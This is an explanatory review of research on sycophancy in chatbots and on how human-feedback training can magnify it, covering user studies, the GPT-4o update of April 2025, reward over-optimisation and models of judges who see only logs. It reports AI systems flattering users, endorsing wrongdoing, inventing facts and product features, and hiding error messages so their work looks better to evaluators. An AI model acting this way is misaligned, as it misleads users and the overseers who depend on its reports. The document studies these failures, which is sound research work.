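In the largest study of this kind, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them on average. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts on which they took a clear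 position, including copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

According to the abstract, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. The preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, gives the rates for the advice questions. Human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39.1% of cases, while the models' rates ranged from 77.2% to 94.3% and averaged about 87%. The gap on these questions is 48 points, so the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did, whereas a rate 49% higher than the human one would have been 58%.

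These rates cover only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action. The researchers excluded the rest, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's answers and 68% of the human ones. Explicit endorsements made up 12% of all answers from the human advisers, 39% from GPT-5, 18% from Claude and 11% from Mistral-7B, one of the smaller models. By this measure, most models still endorse users more often than people do, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how one counts noncommittal answers.

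How sycophantic chatbots appear also depends on which people they are compared with. The human advice came from newspaper columnists and popular Reddit comments, and strangers on Reddit can be blunt. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter in *Science*, the researchers accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of criticism from each.

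Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to find out what users thought of such answers. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants rated the quality of the approving replies 9% to 15% higher, or roughly half a point to a point on a seven-point scale. They trusted the approving chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced afterwards that they were right, and less willing to apologise or make amends.

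The live experiment compared approval with disapproval and did not test accuracy. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the user described. Nobody established who had been right in each conflict, so some of the lower ratings may have gone to unfair criticism. The imagined disputes are better evidence, because the critical reply at least matched the verdict of a crowd. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left neutral replies out of all the experiments because readers often took them for approval.

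Participants did not seem to know that they were choosing flattery. Stanford University (2026), where the researchers work, gives an example of flattery that can easily pass for analysis. A user who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed asked whether this was wrong. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship beyond money. In written comments after the live experiment, 7% of participants who had talked to the approving chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had talked to the critical one. People who want an objective answer may rate an agreeable one highly because they mistake it for an objective one.

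Other people choose an agreeable chatbot for its company. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people held short conversations with a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it often said that it understood them best or was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who picked the challenging assistant more often praised its objectivity.

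The assistants people already use may be close to the sycophantic end of the scale. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an assistant designed to be objective a mean rating of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. An unmodified assistant received similar ratings to the sycophantic versions. Although participants rated the objective assistant lower, their conversations with it were about as long as those in the other conditions.

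Ratings from everyday use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations in which a chatbot's replies risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Rated replies in conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than rated replies overall. Users rate only some replies, usually right away, so these ratings are weak evidence of how they felt later.

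### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In 2025, OpenAI gave such ratings more weight in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the evening of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

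A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described what had gone wrong. The company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

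User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' reactions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

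The episode is the clearest public case of user approval contributing to a worse model, but it is weaker evidence about factual accuracy. OpenAI did not report that the model had become worse at answering factual questions. It also called its diagnosis an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

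Users' opinions also changed over time. OpenAI recognised the problem within three days of the release, while monitoring user feedback and other signals. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and overlooked how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user who enjoys one flattering reply may tire of the tenth, and a rating collected after the first would not reflect that.

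### Judgements with no preference behind them

So far we have assumed that a judge's recorded choice reflects a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, then answered differently when asked again months later.

They found the same behaviour in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which an annotator's two scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, and 14 as preferences that annotators had made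 up on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The classifications were the researchers' own, and all 44 cases came from the inconsistent part of the data, so the proportions do not apply to annotations in general.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Among requests that the researchers judged equivalent, about one in six pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

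Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by simulating the small panels common in annotation. They drew five annotators at a time and recorded whether the majority rated a request above 50 for harm. In their main result, removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of requests. An appendix reports that 17 labels changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a panel of five could easily vote either way on a borderline request. But chance doesn't explain why the more consistent annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average.

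PluriHarms records judgements of harm, about which people can reasonably disagree, so the 18.6% figure is not an error rate for factual answers. If annotators with no view on a factual question choose at random, they shrink the accurate answer's lead but don't reverse it. If they all lean the same way, they introduce a bias. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's website for comparing chatbots, warns that some visitors may vote based on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully. A long, confident answer could then collect most of the votes from people who have no opinion on its content.

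Ghafouri and colleagues don't recommend abandoning human feedback. They accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models. Repeating 5% of the items would be enough to detect the least reliable annotators and would add about 5% to the cost.

### When preference and accuracy agree

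People also prefer true answers often enough that training on their judgements has coincided with gains in truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that includes many questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3, including on the questions not chosen this way. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the gain. Its introduction says InstructGPT gave such answers "about twice as often", while its results section calls the improvement small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

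When the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to decline to answer where GPT-3 confidently stated falsehoods. As with the drop in made-up information, some of the gain may have come from the written examples. Even so, the comparison shows that a model can be more truthful after preference-based training than the pretrained model it started from.

Three quantities determine whether a true answer beats a false one. Let q be the share of judges who can tell which answer is true, h the share of those judges who then choose it, and g the share of the remaining judges who choose it for some other reason. On any one question, the true answer wins more than half of the comparisons when

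q·h + (1 − q)·g > 1/2.

If every judge who recognises the truth chooses it, and the other judges choose the true answer only 20% of the time because the false one sounds better, more than 37.5% of judges must recognise the truth for the true answer to win a majority of choices. If the two answers are almost equally appealing, so that the other judges choose the true one 40% of the time, the threshold falls to about 17%. If the other judges choose the true answer 20% of the time, and a fifth of those who recognise the truth still choose the more pleasant false answer, more than half of all judges must recognise the truth.

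Judges are more likely to recognise the truth when they can see the evidence. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which annotators compared 96 pairs of conversations, with the background information needed to judge the final answers. They rated 39 of the pairs equally good. In the other 57, they preferred the answer that an automatic grader had scored as more correct 41 times (72%). With so few comparisons, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 82%. Even with the evidence, the annotators disagreed with the grader on the remaining 16 pairs, and on harder questions there may be no evidence that a judge can follow.

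Presentation affects g. The reward model scores corrections differently when they include an explanation, which suggests that a developer can raise g by training on explained corrections. A developer can also raise it by comparing answers of similar length and tone.

The remaining quantity, h, depends on what the judge wants from the answer. An annotator reading a stranger's question about vitamins has little reason to prefer a comforting myth, but someone asking about their own conduct may have several reasons. What the user has asked for can also matter. When Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with the user asking for truthful answers and the assistant agreeing to give them, the same Claude 2 reward model selected fewer sycophantic replies. They tested this change on a reward model, so it is still unclear whether people who had asked for the truth would also rate it more highly.

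## How training magnifies a bias in human judgement

If judges slightly favour answers that agree with the user on some question, the trained model can end up favouring agreement much more than they do. How far it moves depends on how often the model agreed with the user before this training and on how strongly the developer optimises. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive this relationship mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, along with the condition under which the same training makes a model less sycophantic.

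### Reweighting the base policy

Shapira and colleagues start from the usual penalised objective but write the penalty as 1/β. In their notation β measures the strength of optimisation, so a large β means a weak penalty, the reverse of the notation used earlier. For a single question, the policy π should maximise

E[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

To solve this, write each reward r(y) as (1/β) · log exp(βr(y)). The reward and the penalty then combine into

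(1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*), where π*(y) = π_base(y) · exp(βr(y)) / Z

and Z is the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's answers. The term with log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π* itself, the exact solution that Rafailov and colleagues set out, in the new notation.

Now let g(y) be any feature of an answer, for example 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Its average under π* is the base policy's average of g · exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the base policy's average of g gives the covariance theorem:

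change in g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the base policy's answers. Training makes a feature more common exactly when answers with that feature tend to have larger weights exp(βr). Nothing in the proof is specific to sycophancy. If g records whether an answer is accurate, the same formula gives the change in accuracy.

For a yes-or-no feature such as agreement, let p be the share of the base policy's answers that agree. The theorem becomes

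change in agreement = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ the average among correcting ones. When optimisation is weak, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula reduces to

change in agreement ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (reward gap).

The reward gap is the average reward for answers that agree with the user minus the average reward for those that correct them. Weak optimisation raises sycophancy when the gap is positive and lowers it when the gap is negative.

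### From judges' choices to the reward gap

The reward gap comes from mixed pairs, in which a judge compares an agreeing answer with a correcting one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds that the judge chooses the first over the second. If the judges' choices fit that formula and the reward model has learned them perfectly, the reward gap is the judges' log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer, averaged over all mixed pairs.

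Suppose that the base policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and that all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another. If judges pick the agreeing answer in 62% of pairs that contain one of each, the reward gap is log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. At β = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2 × 0.49), or about 2.66. The odds rise from 0.43 to 1.14, which is a 53% chance of agreement. If judges instead pick the agreeing answer in 38% of these pairs, the odds shrink by the same factor, and agreement falls to 14%. Changing β gives the following results.

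| Strength of optimisation (β) | Agreement if judges pick it 62% of the time | Agreement if judges pick it 38% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 2 | 53% | 14% |
| 5 | 83% | 4% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.3% |

The procedure is the same in both columns, but it moves the model away from the accurate answer with one group of judges and towards it with the other. In both cases, a lean of 12 points from an even split becomes near-unanimity if the developer optimises hard enough.

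The reward gap can be negative even when judges usually prefer agreement, because it averages log-odds, which gives lopsided contests extra weight. Suppose that nine in ten corrections are curt, and judges prefer an agreeing answer to them 60% of the time. The tenth explains the mistake well, and judges prefer it to an agreeing answer 99% of the time. Judges then pick agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward gap is negative. With β = 1 and a base policy that agrees 30% of the time, training reduces agreement to about 4%, while well-explained corrections rise from 7% of answers to 91%. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist however large the majority for agreement is.

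Rare, high-scoring answers can also reduce accuracy. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0, while 99% of agreeing answers have a reward of −0.5 and the other 1%, which are unusually persuasive, have a reward of 5. Judges pick the correction in about 62% of mixed pairs, and the average reward gap is clearly negative. At β = 0.5, agreement falls from 30% to 28%, as the weak-optimisation rule predicts. At β = 1, it rises to 47%, because exp(5) is so large that the few persuasive answers outweigh all the low-scoring ones. A developer who measured only the average gap would expect training to reduce sycophancy, but it could increase it instead. Sharma and colleagues in effect searched for such answers when they looked through thousands of replies for the most persuasive defence of a myth.

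Real choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, which requires log-odds to add up, so that the margins of A over B and of B over C fix the margin of A over C. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers that breaks this rule. The judges' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, yet the best-fitting reward model scores agreeing answers 0.07 lower on average. They also give a condition that rules out this reversal. If all the choice probabilities on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions of them are off by ε on average, the model scores agreeing answers higher on average whenever the judges' average log-odds in favour of agreement exceed ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.22, which a uniform 62% preference for agreement would exceed.

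### Why a confident base policy resists

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy gives each kind of answer half the time, and close to zero when it almost always gives the same kind. If a base policy has learned the facts and agrees with the false belief only 1% of the time, training with β = 2 and judges who pick agreement in 62% of mixed pairs raises agreement only to 2.6%. The same training raises agreement to 53% for the policy that started at 30%.

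A base policy's confidence in the right answer gives limited protection, because training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor wherever they start. At β = 10, the policy that started at 1% would agree 57% of the time. Confident mistakes are also hard to train away. A base policy that endorses a myth 99% of the time still endorses it 97% of the time at β = 2, even if judges prefer the correction in 62% of pairs. Under this kind of training, good judges improve accuracy most where the base policy already gives the right answer reasonably often.

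### Tests on reward models and trained policies

To find out how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used trivia questions and questions about popular misconceptions. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user asked whether the model was sure of its first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's position and 64 when told to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The average reward was higher for agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, with similar rates for all three reward models. Corrections scored higher on most of the other prompts, and on more than half of prompts overall.

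The researchers then sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a second model. The covariance theorem has a version for best-of-N, which weights each answer by N · U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher. With N = 32, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 23 times as likely, and an average answer is almost never selected. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts with a positive gap and decreased on those with a negative one. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

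Since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, the best-of-N result shows that a gap measured on scripted answers also appears in answers another model writes, but not what caused the gap. The two sets of instructions may also have produced answers in different styles, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or enthusiasm, so part of the gap may be a preference for an encouraging tone. At least one prompt, in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, contains no false belief to correct.

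The proofs also assume a reward model fitted to unlimited data and a policy that reaches the exact solution on every question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested how closely real training follows the weak-optimisation formula. They altered reward models to give more or less credit for features such as headings, lists and closing summaries. They computed the covariance between each feature and the change in reward on sampled answers, then carried out 54 training runs. Two of the eight altered reward models made answers grow out of control. For the other six, the covariance correctly predicted the direction of change in all 20 cases where the forecast was consistent across starting policies, and it accounted for 82% of the response in formatting and length.

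After 200 steps, the policies had moved about a quarter as far as the theory predicts. Cutting the KL penalty by three quarters slightly less than doubled the eventual change in formatting, whereas the exact solution implies a fourfold increase. These experiments used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and did not involve agreement with users. If agreement behaves the same way, the table above gives the right directions but exaggerates how far a policy would move at each β.

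Another idealisation may make the theory too optimistic. The exact solution treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* points out that a dataset full of valid claims can rightly reward agreement with those claims, yet still teach a model to agree in general. Sycophancy could then increase even on questions where the judges preferred the correction.

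The same work also measured amplification during training, with a language model as the judge. The researchers identified 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. Claude Opus turned each value into a grading guide. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model with each guide, and again with a guide that prioritised the opposite value. After 10 steps, inappropriate agreement was 0.3 percentage points more common under the guides that emphasised the values than under the opposing guides. The difference grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps and 3.0 points after 1,000. By then, it was positive for all 20 values. With guides based on 20 randomly chosen values, the difference was positive for some values and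 negative for others.

A reward gap can also arise without any judge who likes agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The rate at which it abandoned a correct answer when the user objected rose from 12% to 32% after direct preference optimisation, although the training data contained no overt examples of this behaviour. For about half of the preference pairs, nobody compared the answers. The developers labelled the answer from a large Qwen model "chosen" and the answer from a small one "rejected", assuming that the large model's answers would be better.

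The large Qwen model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to an objection. Training on such pairs implicitly rewards whatever the large model does more often than the small one, including giving in. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels on these pairs and trained on them, the rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. The covariance theorem still describes what happened, but the bias came from the choice of models that wrote the answers. A rise in sycophancy after preference-based training therefore does not prove that human judges preferred it. A rise is also not inevitable. In Tülu 3, whose preference pairs came from a varied pool of models and a GPT judge, the rate fell slightly at the same stage.

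### Users who rate answers to their own questions

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that human feedback produces a larger reward gap when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. An independent annotator may know that the user's belief is false, but users who hold the belief will tend to choose the answer that matches it because it looks correct to them, even if they don't want flattery.

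They did not test the conjecture, and the available comparisons give it mixed support. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports how much more often judges preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the margin was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on replies to their own prompts, 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. For contested factual claims, however, the margin was slightly larger in HH-RLHF (9.8 points) than in Chatbot Arena (7.8 points). The datasets also differ in their instructions to judges and in the models that wrote the answers. The user ratings in OpenAI's GPT-4o update also came from people judging replies to their own messages, but the company did not isolate the effect of those ratings. A clean test would have users and strangers rate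 the same pairs of answers.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimised reward models

The problem of optimising an imperfect measure is older than chatbots. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in reward models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they had a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, label 100,000 pairs of answers in place of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on those labels and then optimised policies against the smaller models.

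The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: d · (k − m · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (k − m · log d).

The constants k and m differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = k/(2m) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Above that number, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Like early stopping, the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

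Random noise alone would not make the gold score fall. If a reward model's score is the gold score plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores two points above average has a gold score that is, on average, one point above average. Half of the apparent improvement is error, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. For the gold score to fall, the errors must get worse among the answers that training selects.

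Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a reward model's very large errors are rare enough, loosening the KL penalty can improve the true result without limit. If they are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the base policy. The reward models they measured appeared to fall into the first, safer case. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models that reverse the ranking of the best answers with others that reverse the ranking of the worst. It finds that errors among the best answers do little visible harm under light optimisation, but performance collapses as optimisation continues. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that is wrong by the same amount on every answer does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly.

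The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods such as direct preference optimisation, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits it well.

Over-optimisation is a different failure from the one Shapira and colleagues describe. The gold model stood in for a human judge, so its falling score shows R_train diverging from R_human, in Wen and colleagues' terms, and doesn't directly measure accuracy. Stopping earlier or collecting more comparisons can reduce over-optimisation, but neither removes a bias that the judges themselves hold. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data in their proofs, and the reward gap remains.

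Extra comparisons also bring diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If the data is the limiting factor, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%. Allowing a larger divergence without more data risks over-optimisation. They tested the formula with a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted closely.

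The behaviours that grow under over-optimisation depend on the reward model. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues trained small policies against two reward models and checked the results with two stronger ones. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward did not appear in the stronger models' scores, which levelled off instead of collapsing. One reward model, built on Qwen, gave higher scores to invented details than to honest uncertainty. Policies trained against it made up facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, compared with 83% and 95% for the two starting policies.

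The other reward model, built on Llama, gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, such as explanations of how to look something up. One policy trained against it left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10%, and its share of correct answers fell from 41% to 21%. The other policy left 98% unanswered, and its share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. Sycophancy hardly changed in any of the policies, because both reward models gave about the same score to answers whether or not they followed a user's wrong suggestion, which left almost no reward gap for training to magnify.

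## Answers the judge cannot check

A judge with no bias towards agreement can still reward a false answer if the judge does not see the evidence against it. People who ask a chatbot to summarise ten web pages have usually not read the pages, and those who ask an agent to repair a program usually read its final report, not the hundreds of commands it ran. Few of them can tell whether the summary or report is true, so their ratings depend largely on how it looks.

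### What a silent log is worth

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of such a judge. An agent passes through a sequence of states s, which has a true value G(s). The judge sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and several different sequences can produce the same log. The judge therefore has a belief B(s′ | o), which is the probability that sequence s′ lies behind the log o, and scores the log by its average value under that belief:

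G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all sequences s′.

The judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with G_obs in place of the true value. If a developer fits an ordinary reward model to unlimited choices like these, the model recovers G_obs, apart from a constant. Training then rewards the agent for how good its work looks to the judge. Lang and colleagues consider their assumptions generous, because this judge knows what every outcome is worth and errs only in guessing what happened.

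In the paper's main example, an agent installs software by typing commands in a terminal, and the judge reads the log. One of the packages, CUDA, may fail to install. The agent can try to install it normally, so that a failure leaves an error message in the log, or it can try while discarding error messages. It can also skip the package. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge cannot tell whether the agent skipped the package or hid a failure.

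Suppose the installation works half the time, and a working package is worth 10 points, a skipped one 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −8, because the user will waste time discovering it. Attempting the installation is then worth 2.5 points on average if the agent shows errors and 1 if it hides them. But suppose a judge who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and otherwise assumes the package was skipped. The judge gives that log 0.25 × (−8) = −2, which is better than the −5 for an error message. Hiding errors therefore earns an average score of 4, compared with 2.5 for showing them, so training teaches the agent to hide them. Showing errors would score higher only if the judge put the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5%.

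Lang and colleagues simulated this example with a programmed judge. The agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

A judge who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly would score it correctly on average. If the agent always attempts the installation and hides every error, a silent log means the installation failed, so this judge would give a silent log −8. But training changes the agent's behaviour, so a judge who was suspicious enough at the start may not be suspicious enough by the end.

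Greater suspicion doesn't always help. In another of their examples, the agent installs NumPy, a Python package, and the default log records only errors, so an empty log means that the agent either succeeded or skipped the installation. The agent can also produce a detailed log, which is tedious to read but shows that the package was installed. Suppose the installation works nine times in ten. A working package is worth 10 points, or 8 if it comes with the detailed log, and a failed or skipped installation is worth 0. Installing with the default log is best, averaging 9 points.

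| Judge's belief, after a silent log, that the installation worked | Score for installing quietly | Score for the detailed log | Score for skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | 7.2 | 5 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 7.2 | 9 |

An agent learns to produce a tedious, detailed log when the judge is suspicious and to skip the installation when the judge is trusting. Installing quietly is never the best-scoring option at any level of trust, because it looks the same as skipping when it works and shows an error message when it doesn't. The simulations also showed the agent moving from detailed logs to skipping as the judge's trust increased.

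### Why looking best and being best come apart

Lang and colleagues call hiding errors "deceptive inflation" and producing the needless log "overjustification". To define these terms, they measure how much the judge overestimates a policy's work on average (E⁺) and how much it underestimates it (E⁻). They then compare the policy the judge scores highest with the policy that is truly best.

- In deceptive inflation, E⁺ is higher than for the best policy, and so is the judge's average score.
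- In overjustification, E⁻ is lower than for the best policy, and so is the true average value.

If each sequence always produces the same log, and the two policies really differ in both score and value, at least one of these failures must occur. The reason takes one line of algebra. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its average score. In every case, the score minus the true value equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, so

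J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy. J_obs − J is therefore larger, so E⁺ must have risen or E⁻ must have fallen. Deceptive inflation is a rise in E⁺ together with a higher J_obs, and overjustification is a fall in E⁻ together with a lower J.

"Deceptive" here means that the policy systematically creates false beliefs because doing so earns reward, and doesn't imply that the agent intends anything. The theorem gives no estimate of how often judges prefer the wrong policy. A judge with a poor view can still choose the best policy, and Lang and colleagues give an example in which the judge overrates a policy that is optimal.

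For a chatbot, the hidden state might include the sources it consulted, while the judge sees only the answer. Inventing a quotation is like discarding an error message, because it raises the score if the judge thinks invented quotations are rare. Padding a simple answer with references is like producing the tedious log. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the same model to evaluators who could see an agent's full record but don't have time to assess it.

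A developer who knew exactly what the judge believed could try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. The correction found the best policy in three, but in the fourth the agent still hid its errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had turned off error messages, so the developer can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the judge's choices. If the judge considers them equally likely, valuing both at 10 leads to the same choices as valuing success at 0 with error messages on and 20 with them off. A reward model that learned the second pair of values would encourage the agent to turn off error messages, and further feedback on logs would not correct it.

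These simulations have only a few possible actions and a judge whose beliefs the researchers set. They confirm the algebra, but they don't show how language models or people behave.

### A shopping assistant that learned to say yes

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested language models in a situation much like the one Lang and colleagues describe. A customer chooses among three products and can see only their prices. The assistant also has a table of each product's features, which may be incomplete, and the customer asks about one of those features. The researchers took this task and two trained models from their earlier work, *RLHS* (2025), which proposes collecting feedback with the benefit of hindsight. The models' training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

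In one conversation, a customer wants a television with an OLED screen. The assistant's table doesn't give the screen type for options A and B. Before RLHF, Llama 2 7B said so and offered to look for other televisions. After RLHF, it replied that A and B "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks", and mentioned vibrant colours and a wide viewing angle.

To measure this change, Liang and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. In one, the assistant's table showed that the cheapest product had the requested feature. In another, it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the third, it left this information out. A language model classified what the assistant told the customer. The table below gives the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature.

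| Assistant's information | Llama 3 8B before RLHF | Llama 3 8B after RLHF | Llama 2 7B before RLHF | Llama 2 7B after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

Both models became more accurate about features that were present, because they said yes more often about everything. A yes therefore became much less useful to the customer. If features are equally often present, absent and unknown, 73% of Llama 3's positive claims were about products that had the feature before training, compared with 39% after training. An assistant that always said yes would score 33%. The odds of an unfounded yes rose about 21-fold when the feature was unknown and about 16-fold when it was absent.

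Training might have made the models worse at working out what the products were like. To check, Liang and colleagues asked the models about the same features in multiple-choice form and treated the probability they gave to each option as their internal belief. They then compared these beliefs with what the models told customers, using a measure they call the Bullshit Index, after Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth:

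BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(f(1 − f)).

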